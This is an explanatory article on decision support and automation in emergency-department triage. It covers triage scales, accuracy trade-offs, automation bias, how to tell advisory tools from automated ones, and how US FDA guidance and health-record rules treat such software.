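# Decision support and automation in medical triage: when clinicians and patients need to understand a system's reasoning

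## How medical triage works and where software enters

Medical triage sorts patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments use it because more people often arrive than staff can see at once, and treating them in order of arrival could put a patient who is bleeding internally behind one with a sore throat. Armies had always sorted their wounded, but Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, added the rule that still justifies triage: the most dangerously wounded come first, whatever their rank (Basu, 2026, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*).

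Today a nurse usually sorts the patients, but software is increasingly involved. Some programs advise the nurse, some reorder a queue before anyone has looked at it, and some advise patients at home. People who choose, approve or use these programs often have to decide whether someone needs to understand why the software gave a particular answer for a particular patient, or whether proof that it works is enough. The answer depends largely on what triage decides and how it goes wrong.

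### What triage decides and what an error costs

A triage nurse gives each patient an acuity level, usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The level determines how soon a clinician sees the patient, and often where. It is not a diagnosis, and it does not decide who goes home. In the usual US pattern, high-acuity patients go straight to evaluation, low-acuity patients go to a fast-track area that may not use beds, and the patients in the middle wait longest (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*). The nurse has only three to five minutes per patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

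Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent category than the condition requires. Over-triage means giving a more urgent one. They hurt different people.

Under-triage can harm patients by delaying their care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) measures these delays among 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous conditions at 21 emergency departments of the health system Kaiser Permanente in northern California. When nurses under-triaged a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta (the body's main artery), doctors ordered the chest scan about 9 minutes later and a beta-blocker about 18 minutes later than for correctly triaged patients, and the patient spent about an hour longer in the department. For bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered the scan only 2 minutes later but blood-pressure drugs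 33 minutes later. Under-triage made almost no difference for major heart attacks, probably because nurses there follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram whenever they suspect one. A second safeguard can therefore prevent delays when triage is wrong. The study did not measure whether the delays led to death or disability; the evidence that they cause harm comes from other research.

In a crowded department, over-triage can delay the assessment of patients who are truly unwell, as *Improving the Manchester Triage System for Pediatric Emergency Care* (2014) points out, so a hospital can't solve under-triage by calling everyone urgent. Over-triage is also much more common than under-triage. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 5.3 million adult visits to the same 21 departments, estimated that nurses over-triaged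 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, after adjustment for other characteristics. The researchers judged each triage level in hindsight, by the care the patient went on to receive, and some patients deteriorate in ways that no triage nurse could have foreseen.

### One patient on a five-level scale

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States use the scale in that study, the Emergency Severity Index. The nurse answers up to four questions in a fixed order. One of the handbook's cases shows how the questions work.

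A 28-year-old woman arrives with pain across her abdomen. Her last period was eight weeks ago.

- Does she need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing? If so, she is level 1. She does not.
- Is she at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, she is level 2. Suppose the nurse sees no clear sign of it.
- How many kinds of resource will she need? Blood and urine tests together count as one, a CT scan as another, intravenous fluids as another. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, two or more means level 3. Abdominal pain commonly calls for tests and a scan, so she is provisionally level 3.
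- Are her vital signs dangerous? For an adult the warning limits are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. Her heart rate is 120, she takes 22 breaths a minute, and her blood pressure is low at 92/50.

The nurse raises her to level 2. The pattern could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, one growing outside the womb.

A nurse who connected the late period with the pain could have stopped at the second question, because the handbook lists a possible ectopic pregnancy as an example of a high-risk situation. That question relies on judgment, and the Emergency Nurses Association cites research that puts nurses' accuracy on it at about 43%. In this case, the vital signs revealed the risk that the nurse had missed.

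In the Manchester Triage System, common in Europe, the nurse picks one of about fifty flowcharts to match the main complaint, such as "Headache" or "Wounds", then reads down a list of warning signs ranked by priority. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (2017) calls these signs discriminators. The nurse stops at the first one that applies, which determines the patient's category. Each category has a maximum wait of 0, 10, 60, 120 or 240 minutes, whereas the Emergency Severity Index sets no waiting times.

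It is hard to establish which scale sorts patients better. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared the Emergency Severity Index with the Manchester Triage System across nearly 700,000 Dutch emergency department visits. The risk of admission and death rose more steeply with urgency under the Emergency Severity Index. But all the patients triaged with that index came from a single general hospital with two emergency departments, so the hospital may account for some of the difference.

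### From a patient's data to a category

Software can assign the same five levels by a different method. Levin and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the diagnostics group Danaher, describe a tool that three US emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. It uses what the nurse already records on arrival: age, sex, how the patient got there, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. A statistical model fitted to each hospital then estimates the patient's probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital.

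Somebody has to choose the thresholds at which a predicted probability becomes a triage level. This tool recommends level 1 or 2 when the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, and the nurse can assign a different level.

Suppose the model gives the 28-year-old an 8% chance of needing critical care, and the cut-off for level 2 is 5%. The screen shows a 2. If the cut-off were 10%, the screen might show a 3, even though the patient and the estimate were the same. The model bases its estimate on data, but choosing the cut-off means judging how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a patient who needs critical care. Hospital staff can debate that choice without understanding how the model works.

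Hospital records contain no direct measure of urgency, so developers train their models on events that stand in for it, such as death, intensive care, surgery and admission. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes, which makes her level 1, yet she may recover and go home the same day. Her record would then contain none of those four events, and a model trained only on them would count her as low-risk.

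### Four kinds of system

The tool that Levin and colleagues describe suggests an acuity level to a nurse who is with the patient.

Deterioration alarms monitor patients already under care. They recalculate a patient's risk as new vital signs and test results arrive, and alert staff when it crosses a threshold. Because they recalculate each patient's risk many times, even a small false-alarm rate can lead to many false alarms over a hospital stay.

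Image-sorting software analyzes each scan in a queue and moves suspicious ones up the list or notifies a specialist. It can reorder the queue before any person has seen the scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines one class of these devices as those that prioritize time-sensitive images and give no information from the analysis beyond triage and notification.

Symptom checkers and chatbots advise patients directly, suggesting where to seek care and how soon based on the symptoms they type in. One such app, Ada, is among the systems that Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*. No nurse is there to notice that the person looks gray or is short of breath, so the advice depends heavily on the patient's own account. Basu worries that such software will come to treat the ability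 to describe an illness in familiar terms as a sign of medical need.

None of these labels settles who actually decides, which turns on what happens when nobody intervenes.

### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of all other patients whom it leaves unflagged. Both are hard to interpret without the corresponding numbers of patients.

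Suppose 10,000 patients arrive and 300 of them are critically ill. The table shows one tool at two thresholds.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 85% | 75% |
| Critically ill patients flagged | 240 | 270 |
| Critically ill patients missed | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms | 1,455 | 2,425 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 10% |

False alarms outnumber correct alarms in both columns because 9,700 of the patients are not critically ill, and 15% of 9,700 is much more than 80% of 300. Lowering the threshold finds 30 more critically ill patients and raises 970 more false alarms, about 32 for each extra patient found. That is well worth it if each false alarm takes ten seconds of a nurse's time, but probably not if each one takes up a bed.

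Real tools have the same trade-off. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* (2026) tested a Swedish model for ambulance crews on Norwegian trauma records. At one setting, the model would have cut under-triage from 56% to 5% but raised over-triage from 30.6% to 61%. A more cautious setting would have resulted in 16.8% under-triage and 35% over-triage, and no setting improved both rates.

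The area under the curve summarizes a tool's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen critically ill patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who is not critically ill, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure is useful for comparing models, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many patients a tool will miss, since both columns of the table could belong to one tool with one area under the curve. A single overall value can also hide weaker performance in some groups of patients. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the index's area under the curve at one US center was 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 but only 0.754 for those aged 80 and over.

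The natural comparison for triage software is a nurse using an ordinary triage scale. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled the published studies and found a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 81.7% for identifying patients who ended up in intensive care. The tool in the left-hand column is therefore only about as good as the scale that most US hospitals already have. Sax and colleagues found a much lower sensitivity, 65.9%, in their 5.3 million visits. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, since they counted patients who needed any of a list of urgent treatments, including concentrated sugar solution for low blood glucose.

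The 65.9% figure and the 3.3% under-triage rate come from the same visits, but the 3.3% is a share of all visits, and most of those patients were never in danger. About a third of the patients who needed any of the listed urgent treatments were assigned level 3, 4 or 5, as were 14% of the sickest, who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival. Buyers who are quoted a low under-triage rate should ask which patients it was calculated from.

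### Automation bias and reasoning that is hard to see

All these figures describe a tool on its own, so they don't measure how a nurse responds to its advice. A nurse may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion too readily or to miss what it does not flag. Abdalhalim and colleagues list this kind of over-reliance among the risks of AI triage.

In the example, a nurse still sees the 60 patients whom the tool misses. Suppose she would have caught 40 of them unaided but catches only 25 because she is reassured by the tool's low-priority recommendation. Then 15 patients lose their place in the queue because of the tool, though its sensitivity is still 80%. The tool may more than make up for this by finding patients she would have overlooked. Staff can also make the opposite error and trust the tool too little. When six flags in seven are false, they may start to dismiss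 all flags, including the correct ones.

One remedy is for the nurse to check the tool's reasoning, but that reasoning may be hard to see. On the Emergency Severity Index, it can be stated in a sentence, such as "level 2, because her heart rate is 120 and the limit is 100." Many machine-learning models can't be summarized this way because they combine many interacting inputs, as *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (2026) describes. The effect of a fast heartbeat may depend on age, temperature and complaint all at once. The model learns these combinations through training rather than from written rules. Training adjusts its internal weights, sometimes millions of them, until its predictions fit past records, and reading the weights would tell a clinician almost nothing. Trade secrecy is a separate obstacle, since a company may keep even a simple formula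 or its thresholds confidential. Publishing a complex model would end the secrecy but still leave the model hard to understand. One of the 18 Shanghai emergency nurses whom Mao and colleagues interviewed said of AI triage that "we do not know what its judgment logic is". Developers can attach an explanation to each recommendation, as they did for the tool that Levin and colleagues describe, but the explanation may not reflect how the model produced the recommendation.

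## Telling a tool that advises from a tool that decides

An explanation can change a patient's triage category only if somebody reads it in time. With some tools, a nurse could do that for every patient, but with others the output takes effect before any professional sees it.

Clinical decision support gives a health professional information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. In automated triage, the software's output takes effect unless a person intervenes, or no professional takes part at all. Product names don't reliably show which kind of tool a hospital has, so it is safer to classify a tool by what happens when people use it. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), which draws on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI, reports that systems promoted as autonomous still operate under near-total human oversight. Conversely, according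 to *Beyond Automation*, a process with a human formally in the loop can remain "substantively machine-led" if clinicians lack the time, authority or information to challenge the output.

### Stages and scales of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In triage, software acquires information when it copies a patient's heart rate from the monitor into her record. It analyzes information when it estimates an 8% chance that she will need critical care. It selects a decision when it uses that estimate to assign her to triage level 2, and it implements the decision when it puts her in the level 2 queue.

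A tool that suggests an acuity level and software that reorders a radiology queue may both gather data, analyze it and select an option without human help. They differ in who carries out the decision. A nurse assigns the acuity level, whereas the software reorders the queue itself.

The same paper includes a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic work. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this step changes the kind of role the person has, even though it looks like any other step on the scale. They call an approval requirement a gate and a veto window a switch. Suppose the triage nurse leaves her desk for ten minutes to help with a resuscitation. With a gate, patients pile up without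 a category, which is bad but visible. With a switch, the software's categories take effect as each countdown runs out, and nobody has any reason to notice the wrong ones.

Scales written for medicine don't always make the break between advising and deciding easy to see. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) describes the categories that the American Medical Association added to its billing codes in 2022. Assistive software detects something that a physician might miss, augmentative software analyzes or measures, and autonomous software draws its own clinical conclusions. The autonomous category has three levels. At the highest, the software acts, and a professional who objects has to intervene. At the lowest, it offers options that a professional must act on, so a tool classed as autonomous may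 still need a clinician to act before its output has any effect.

PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a report from a US institute that evaluates health technology, illustrates its scale with blood-pressure treatment. At level 2, the software recommends a change of medication and a clinician must approve it. At level 3, which PHTI calls "supervised autonomy", the software tells patients to change their dose, and clinicians intervene only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. If no reading does, the dose can change without any clinician having to act, although the word "supervised" might suggest otherwise.

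*Toward Autonomous Clinics* warns that a single autonomy label can hide such differences, and recommends reporting separately what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who can override it. Legal categories have a related weakness. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that European device law uses intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives one, but the software's practical influence depends on how people behave.

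### Four questions about a tool in use

A hospital has to choose a single decision to examine before it can classify a tool. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, which makes the driver a gate, but chooses its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a switch. A triage product can also combine several decisions, and the answers below may differ for each.

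1. Does a professional see the patient before the output takes effect? An output takes effect when it changes something for the patient, such as a place in the queue, a room or a message. Seeing the patient is worth more than seeing the score.
2. What happens if nobody responds? Staff can find out by leaving a recommendation for a test patient unanswered and watching where the test patient ends up. This is more reliable than the manual, since a hospital may have changed the settings.
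3. Does that professional have the time and information to disagree? *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists what a clinician needs for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system's intended use and of how it fails, access to the underlying clinical information, enough time and authority to reject the output, and a safe way to carry on when the system is down.
4. Does disagreement ever occur, and what does it cost the person who disagrees? Override records show whether it occurs. To learn the cost, someone has to ask the nurses. It may be extra typing, an awkward call to a supervisor, or blame if the patient does badly.

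A tool automates a triage decision if no professional sees the patient first, or if its output takes effect when nobody responds. If a professional must act but has no time to disagree, or would face too much trouble for disagreeing, the tool is only nominally decision support, and a hospital should ask for the same evidence it would demand of an automated tool. Otherwise, the tool is decision support in practice. Automation isn't necessarily worse, since an attentive supervisor with a veto may protect patients better than a required approval that everyone gives without looking.

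### What 30 seconds per patient costs

A nurse's workload can show whether she has time to disagree with the tool. A nurse who triages 15 patients an hour has four minutes for each, which is within the three to five minutes that Mao and colleagues report. Reading explanations for 30 seconds per patient would take 7.5 minutes of that hour.

She can find the time by cutting each assessment to three and a half minutes. Or she can keep the full four minutes, in which case each patient takes four and a half and she sees about 13 an hour. If 15 an hour keep arriving, the queue grows by nearly two patients an hour, or ten over six hours. The explanations may well help her correct some categories, but they also make everyone in the queue wait longer.

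A clinician could open the explanation only when she disagrees with the suggested triage level. If she disagrees about three patients an hour, she spends a minute and a half of that hour reading. But she then never sees the explanation when she accepts a wrong level, which is when automation bias harms patients.

The tool may also save time. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) cites evidence that automated triage systems reduced the average assessment from 8.5 minutes to 5.2. The 3.3 minutes saved is enough time for six 30-second explanations, though a department that already allows only four minutes per assessment has less to save. Managers decide how the saved time is used. If a hospital buys the tool so that each nurse can see more patients, and staffs its shifts accordingly, the nurse has no more time to question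 a recommendation than before.

### Five tools classified

The table shows who sees the patient and what happens by default in a typical setup. Different settings can change either one.

| Tool | Does a professional see the patient or scan first? | If nobody responds | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acuity suggestion shown to a nurse | Yes | The patient has no category yet | Support, if the nurse can realistically disagree |
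| Sepsis alarm | Yes, before any treatment | Care continues as before | Support for treatment |
| Reordered radiology queue | No | The new order stands | Automated triage; the diagnosis stays with the radiologist |
| Removal of low-risk cases from human review | No | Nobody reviews the case | Automated triage |
| Chatbot that tells a patient to stay at home | No | The patient has only the chatbot's advice | Automated triage |

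**Acuity suggestion.** *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system piloted in nine emergency departments in Shanghai. The system takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyzes the patient's main complaint and recommends one of four urgency levels. The nurse can accept, question or override the recommendation and remains responsible for the final decision, so on paper the system is clearly decision support.

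The consequences of disagreeing with the system are less clear. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 nurses who had used it for at least three months. Nurses who felt able to use, question or override the system without fear of blame had more favorable attitudes toward it. This association was about as strong as the one for finding the system's reasons understandable (standardized coefficients of 0.40 and 0.39). Because the survey recorded opinions at one point in time, it can't show that reducing fear of blame would change nurses' attitudes, let alone how often they override the system. But the results do suggest that adding explanations solves only part of the problem if a hospital punishes honest disagreement.

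A small design change would also alter the classification. If the software entered its own triage level in the record and left the nurse to correct it, a nurse too busy to respond would in effect have accepted that level.

A sepsis alarm prompts staff to examine a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It only advises on treatment, because nobody gives antibiotics if staff ignore it. Staff are used to disagreeing with alarms. Aqtam and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 72% to 99% for patient-monitoring systems in general. If nine alarms in ten are false and each takes three minutes to check, staff spend half an hour checking alarms for every real case they find.

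If a ward begins to rely on the alarm and checks patients without an alarm less often, the software has started to determine which patients get less attention, and no one approves that decision. If the alarm also triggers orders for blood tests, the hospital has automated the ordering too, even if a doctor still chooses the treatment.

Software that reorders a radiology queue decides how long patients wait, even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan and is free to disagree with the software about what it shows. The new order takes effect before she opens any scans. Suppose each scan takes six minutes to read and the software moves nine flagged scans ahead of an unflagged one. The patient with the unflagged scan waits 54 minutes longer. If that scan shows a bleed that the software missed, the radiologist can correct the diagnosis but can't undo the delay. To contest the order in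 time, she would have to open unflagged scans early, which is the work the software postponed.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which a radiologist overrides an individual output, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it. When a tool reorders the queue of scans, the committee and the clinical lead have more control over the order than the radiologist who reads the scans. If the software only put a flag beside each scan and left the order alone, the radiologist would decide what to read next, and the tool would be decision support.

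Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that software should act alone on low-risk cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the rest. They call this "autonomous decision support" and apply the criteria to a tool for examining tissue samples. A hospital has to classify the two uses separately, because the software is automating triage when it handles cases alone and advising when it supports clinicians.

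*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a similar design for prostate MRI scans. The software rules out low-risk scans and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Users can also override the software and send a scan to a radiologist, for instance because the image quality is poor. This override helps only in some cases, because someone who glances at a scan may notice a blurred image but will probably miss a small tumor.

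For the scans that the software clears, human control therefore consists mainly of setting the criteria beforehand and checking samples afterward. A small sample can easily miss the software's errors. Suppose the software clears 400 scans, two of which show cancer, and a radiologist rereads 20 of the 400 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the two is about 10%, so finding no cancer in it would be very little evidence that the software had missed none.

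A chatbot that tells a patient to stay at home differs from clinical decision support, even though the patient is free to ignore the advice and go to the hospital. Clinical decision support leaves the decision to a health professional, who can compare the recommendation with training and experience. Patients usually consult a chatbot because they can't judge the urgency themselves. A patient with an unusual kind of chest pain may have no grounds for doubting the answer, and going to the hospital anyway may cost her a day's pay or a large bill.

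A chatbot is classified differently if a professional reviews its advice before the patient receives it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this arrangement in simulated consultations. The system, called g-AMIE, interviewed the patient and drafted a message. One of 20 primary care physicians then reviewed the case, edited the draft if necessary and decided whether there was enough information to send it. The patient might have exactly the same conversation as with an unsupervised chatbot, but the advice would need a physician's approval. The physician still needs enough time to read the case, and sees a record of the conversation rather than the patient.

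### Is every tool with an override button only support?

On a simpler view, this sorting is unnecessary, because if a professional can override the software, the decision belongs to the professional and the tool is support. This view has some merit. The nurse has seen the patient and has the authority to choose another level. Agreeing quickly doesn't prove that she has given up her judgment. A senior doctor may approve a junior colleague's plan within seconds because it is obviously right, and an experienced nurse may need only a glance to confirm level 2 for a man who is sweating and clutching his chest.

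Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate even if it becomes routine and people give it without thinking, because the output can't take effect without it. If the nurse is away from her desk, the process stops.

But stopping when nobody is there is a low standard for a safeguard. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate which people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of large language models, reports repeated warnings in the literature that reviewing each output becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overworked or the output reads fluently enough. An override button shows that the hospital permits disagreement, but whether a nurse can use it depends on how many patients are waiting, which can change between Tuesday morning and Saturday night while the software stays the same.

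A rushed review may still be worth keeping because it may catch gross errors, even if it misses subtle ones. Ten seconds is enough for a reviewer to notice that a patient has blue lips, but not to work out that her late period and abdominal pain are connected.

A low override rate is weak evidence that nurses are accepting recommendations without checking them, because they would rarely need to override a very good tool. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and nurses change 20. If all 20 were wrong and the nurses corrected them, they caught 40% of the errors. If only one of the 20 was wrong, they corrected one error and made 19 new ones. The override rate is 2% in both cases. A hospital therefore has to look at what nurses did with the recommendations that turned out to be wrong, as far as it can identify them in hindsight.

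There is a real risk that doctors will accept a tool's advice only when it matches their own judgment. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would trust or rely on the system if it confirmed their own view. A doctor who uses the software this way does not simply approve whatever it recommends, but she gains very little from it.

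Hospitals can also unintentionally discourage nurses from overriding the tool. Many would want a written reason for each override to help find faults in the tool. If writing one takes a minute, it uses a quarter of the four minutes the nurse has for that patient, while accepting the recommendation takes one click. She may also expect to take the blame alone if her override proves wrong, but to share it if she followed the software. *LAAF* lists the institution's willingness to bear the burden of an override among the things that an oversight mechanism can't guarantee. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by letting nurses choose a reason from a short menu, or by sometimes asking them to justify their agreement as well.

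*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions should specify human oversight instead of presuming it. They should state who reviews the output and when, what information reviewers have, how much scope they have for independent judgment, whether they can reverse the decision, and how the hospital records the review. A hospital could answer these questions separately for its quietest and busiest shifts. If it can't name anyone who has time to disagree with the output on a Saturday night, it should treat the tool's decisions as automated during those hours.

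## What US and European law asks of a triage tool

How US device law treats a triage tool depends largely on whether a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The European Union classifies emergency triage software as high-risk whether it advises or decides, and gives patients some rights to an explanation.

### Four criteria for staying outside US device law

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device in the United States, which puts it under the FDA's oversight. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on January 29, explains how it reads the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and a software function has to meet all of them:

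1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

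Each criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to do. What a nurse has time for on a Saturday night matters only indirectly.

Software that reorders a radiology queue fails because it analyzes scans. Many deterioration alarms fail too. The FDA generally treats vital signs from a single visit as medical information and repeated measurements as a pattern, which includes hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen. A tool can therefore pass if it uses the one heart rate a nurse records on arrival, but not if it rechecks the patient every hour in the waiting room. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurement and sets no exact limit.

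The requirement to use medical information is easier to meet, though it could be a problem for some machine-learning tools. The FDA wants well-understood and accepted sources, such as textbooks or guidelines, to support the relevance of each input. A model might use the hour of arrival to predict admission to intensive care, but its maker would have to show that the connection is accepted in medicine.

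Under the third criterion, the software may inform a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. Registered nurses count as professionals. A ranked list of options meets the criterion, but a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency uses pairs of similar tools to show the limits of this policy.

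| Device rules not enforced | Still regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a care pathway, such as referral to a spine surgeon | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
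| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

The two cardiovascular tools differ in how soon a doctor would have to act, though they could use the same inputs and the same kind of formula and be equally easy for her to follow.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

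The fourth criterion is the closest that US device law comes to requiring an explanation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give the professional:

- the intended use, the intended user and the intended patients;
- the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely;
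- with each output, relevant facts about this patient and any known gaps, such as a missing or corrupted input.

Makers may take another approach if it also allows independent review. Most of the list is general information about the system, and only the facts that accompany each output could explain why a particular patient got a particular recommendation. The FDA adds that it helps if a professional can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant details first.

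A complex or proprietary model can still qualify as non-device software, but a large training set does not make up for missing disclosures. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the tool is still a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, give details of the development and validation data, or identify the key variables that influenced the recommendation.

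The FDA holds that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth criterion, even if it fully discloses the basis of its recommendation, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review that basis. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Software that analyzes a patient's records to detect sepsis or stroke and alerts a professional is therefore a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's written findings and other admission data to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke center. The rule about images doesn't affect this second tool because it doesn't analyze the scan itself.

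The FDA's examples do not include a tool that suggests an acuity level to a triage nurse, and the agency does not specify how many minutes are enough. An emergency acuity tool probably fails the criterion, however good its explanations are. A maker could argue that choosing between levels 4 and 5 is not time-critical, but the same tool also has to identify the patients who can't wait, usually within an assessment of three to five minutes.

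The statute doesn't mention time. The rule about urgent decisions is the FDA's interpretation. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A maker could therefore challenge the rule in court, but selling a sepsis alarm without FDA review in the meantime would be very risky.

The exclusion relies on professionals to check the software's recommendations when they have the information and time to do so. When they don't, the FDA oversees the software's safety and effectiveness. For urgent triage, US law therefore puts more weight on evidence that the tool works than on an explanation for the nurse. The exclusion also depends on professionals catching errors in the recommendations they can review, and studies of whether they do have had mixed results.

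### Did the 2026 guidance relax the rule on urgent decisions?

Some commentators think the rule on time-critical decisions is gone, and the guidance's revisions make that reading understandable. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also treated support for time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion, the one about recommendations. It dropped that condition on January 6, 2026. On January 29, it reissued the guidance with what it called a minor correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decision-making. Someone who read only the revision note could easily conclude that the whole rule had been dropped.

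The rule remains under the fourth criterion, and failing one criterion is enough to make software a device. The new leniency toward single recommendations doesn't help urgent tools either, since it covers only software that meets all the other criteria. The FDA also kept its sepsis and stroke examples, and still gives time-critical decision-making as a reason those tools are devices. It cites "Criterion 3 or 4" in those examples, which fits poorly with the deletion but hardly suggests that urgent tools are now exempt.

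The 2026 guidance relaxed the rules for slower decisions much more than for emergency triage. A maker of software that recommends a single pathway for chronic back pain, for example, now has good reason to expect no enforcement.

### Software that advises patients directly

A symptom checker doesn't qualify for the exclusion, because its users are not health professionals. The FDA states that software giving patients or caregivers recommendations of this kind meets the definition of a device, even if the software explains them clearly.

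The FDA does not review every symptom checker before release. It still applies its other digital-health policies to patient software, and under some of these it does not intend to enforce device rules for low-risk functions. In the 2022 version of its policy on device software, these functions include symptom questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of healthcare facility. A simple symptom checker may therefore face less scrutiny than an acuity tool that a nurse supervises. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain to stay at home is harder to classify as low-risk. Intended use matters here too, and a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot may argue that it never intended the product for medical advice.

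### US health-record software loses its model cards

Many predictive tools reach nurses through the hospital's electronic health record. A separate federal rule, HTI-1, has required developers of certified record software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health-technology association HIMSS, quotes a broad definition of these tools. The definition covers technology that learns relationships from training or example data and uses them to produce outputs such as predictions, classifications or recommendations, whatever the level of risk.

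Since January 2025, users have had access to 31 "source attributes" for each such tool, in a list often called a model card. The list includes who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its training data, its known risks, and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

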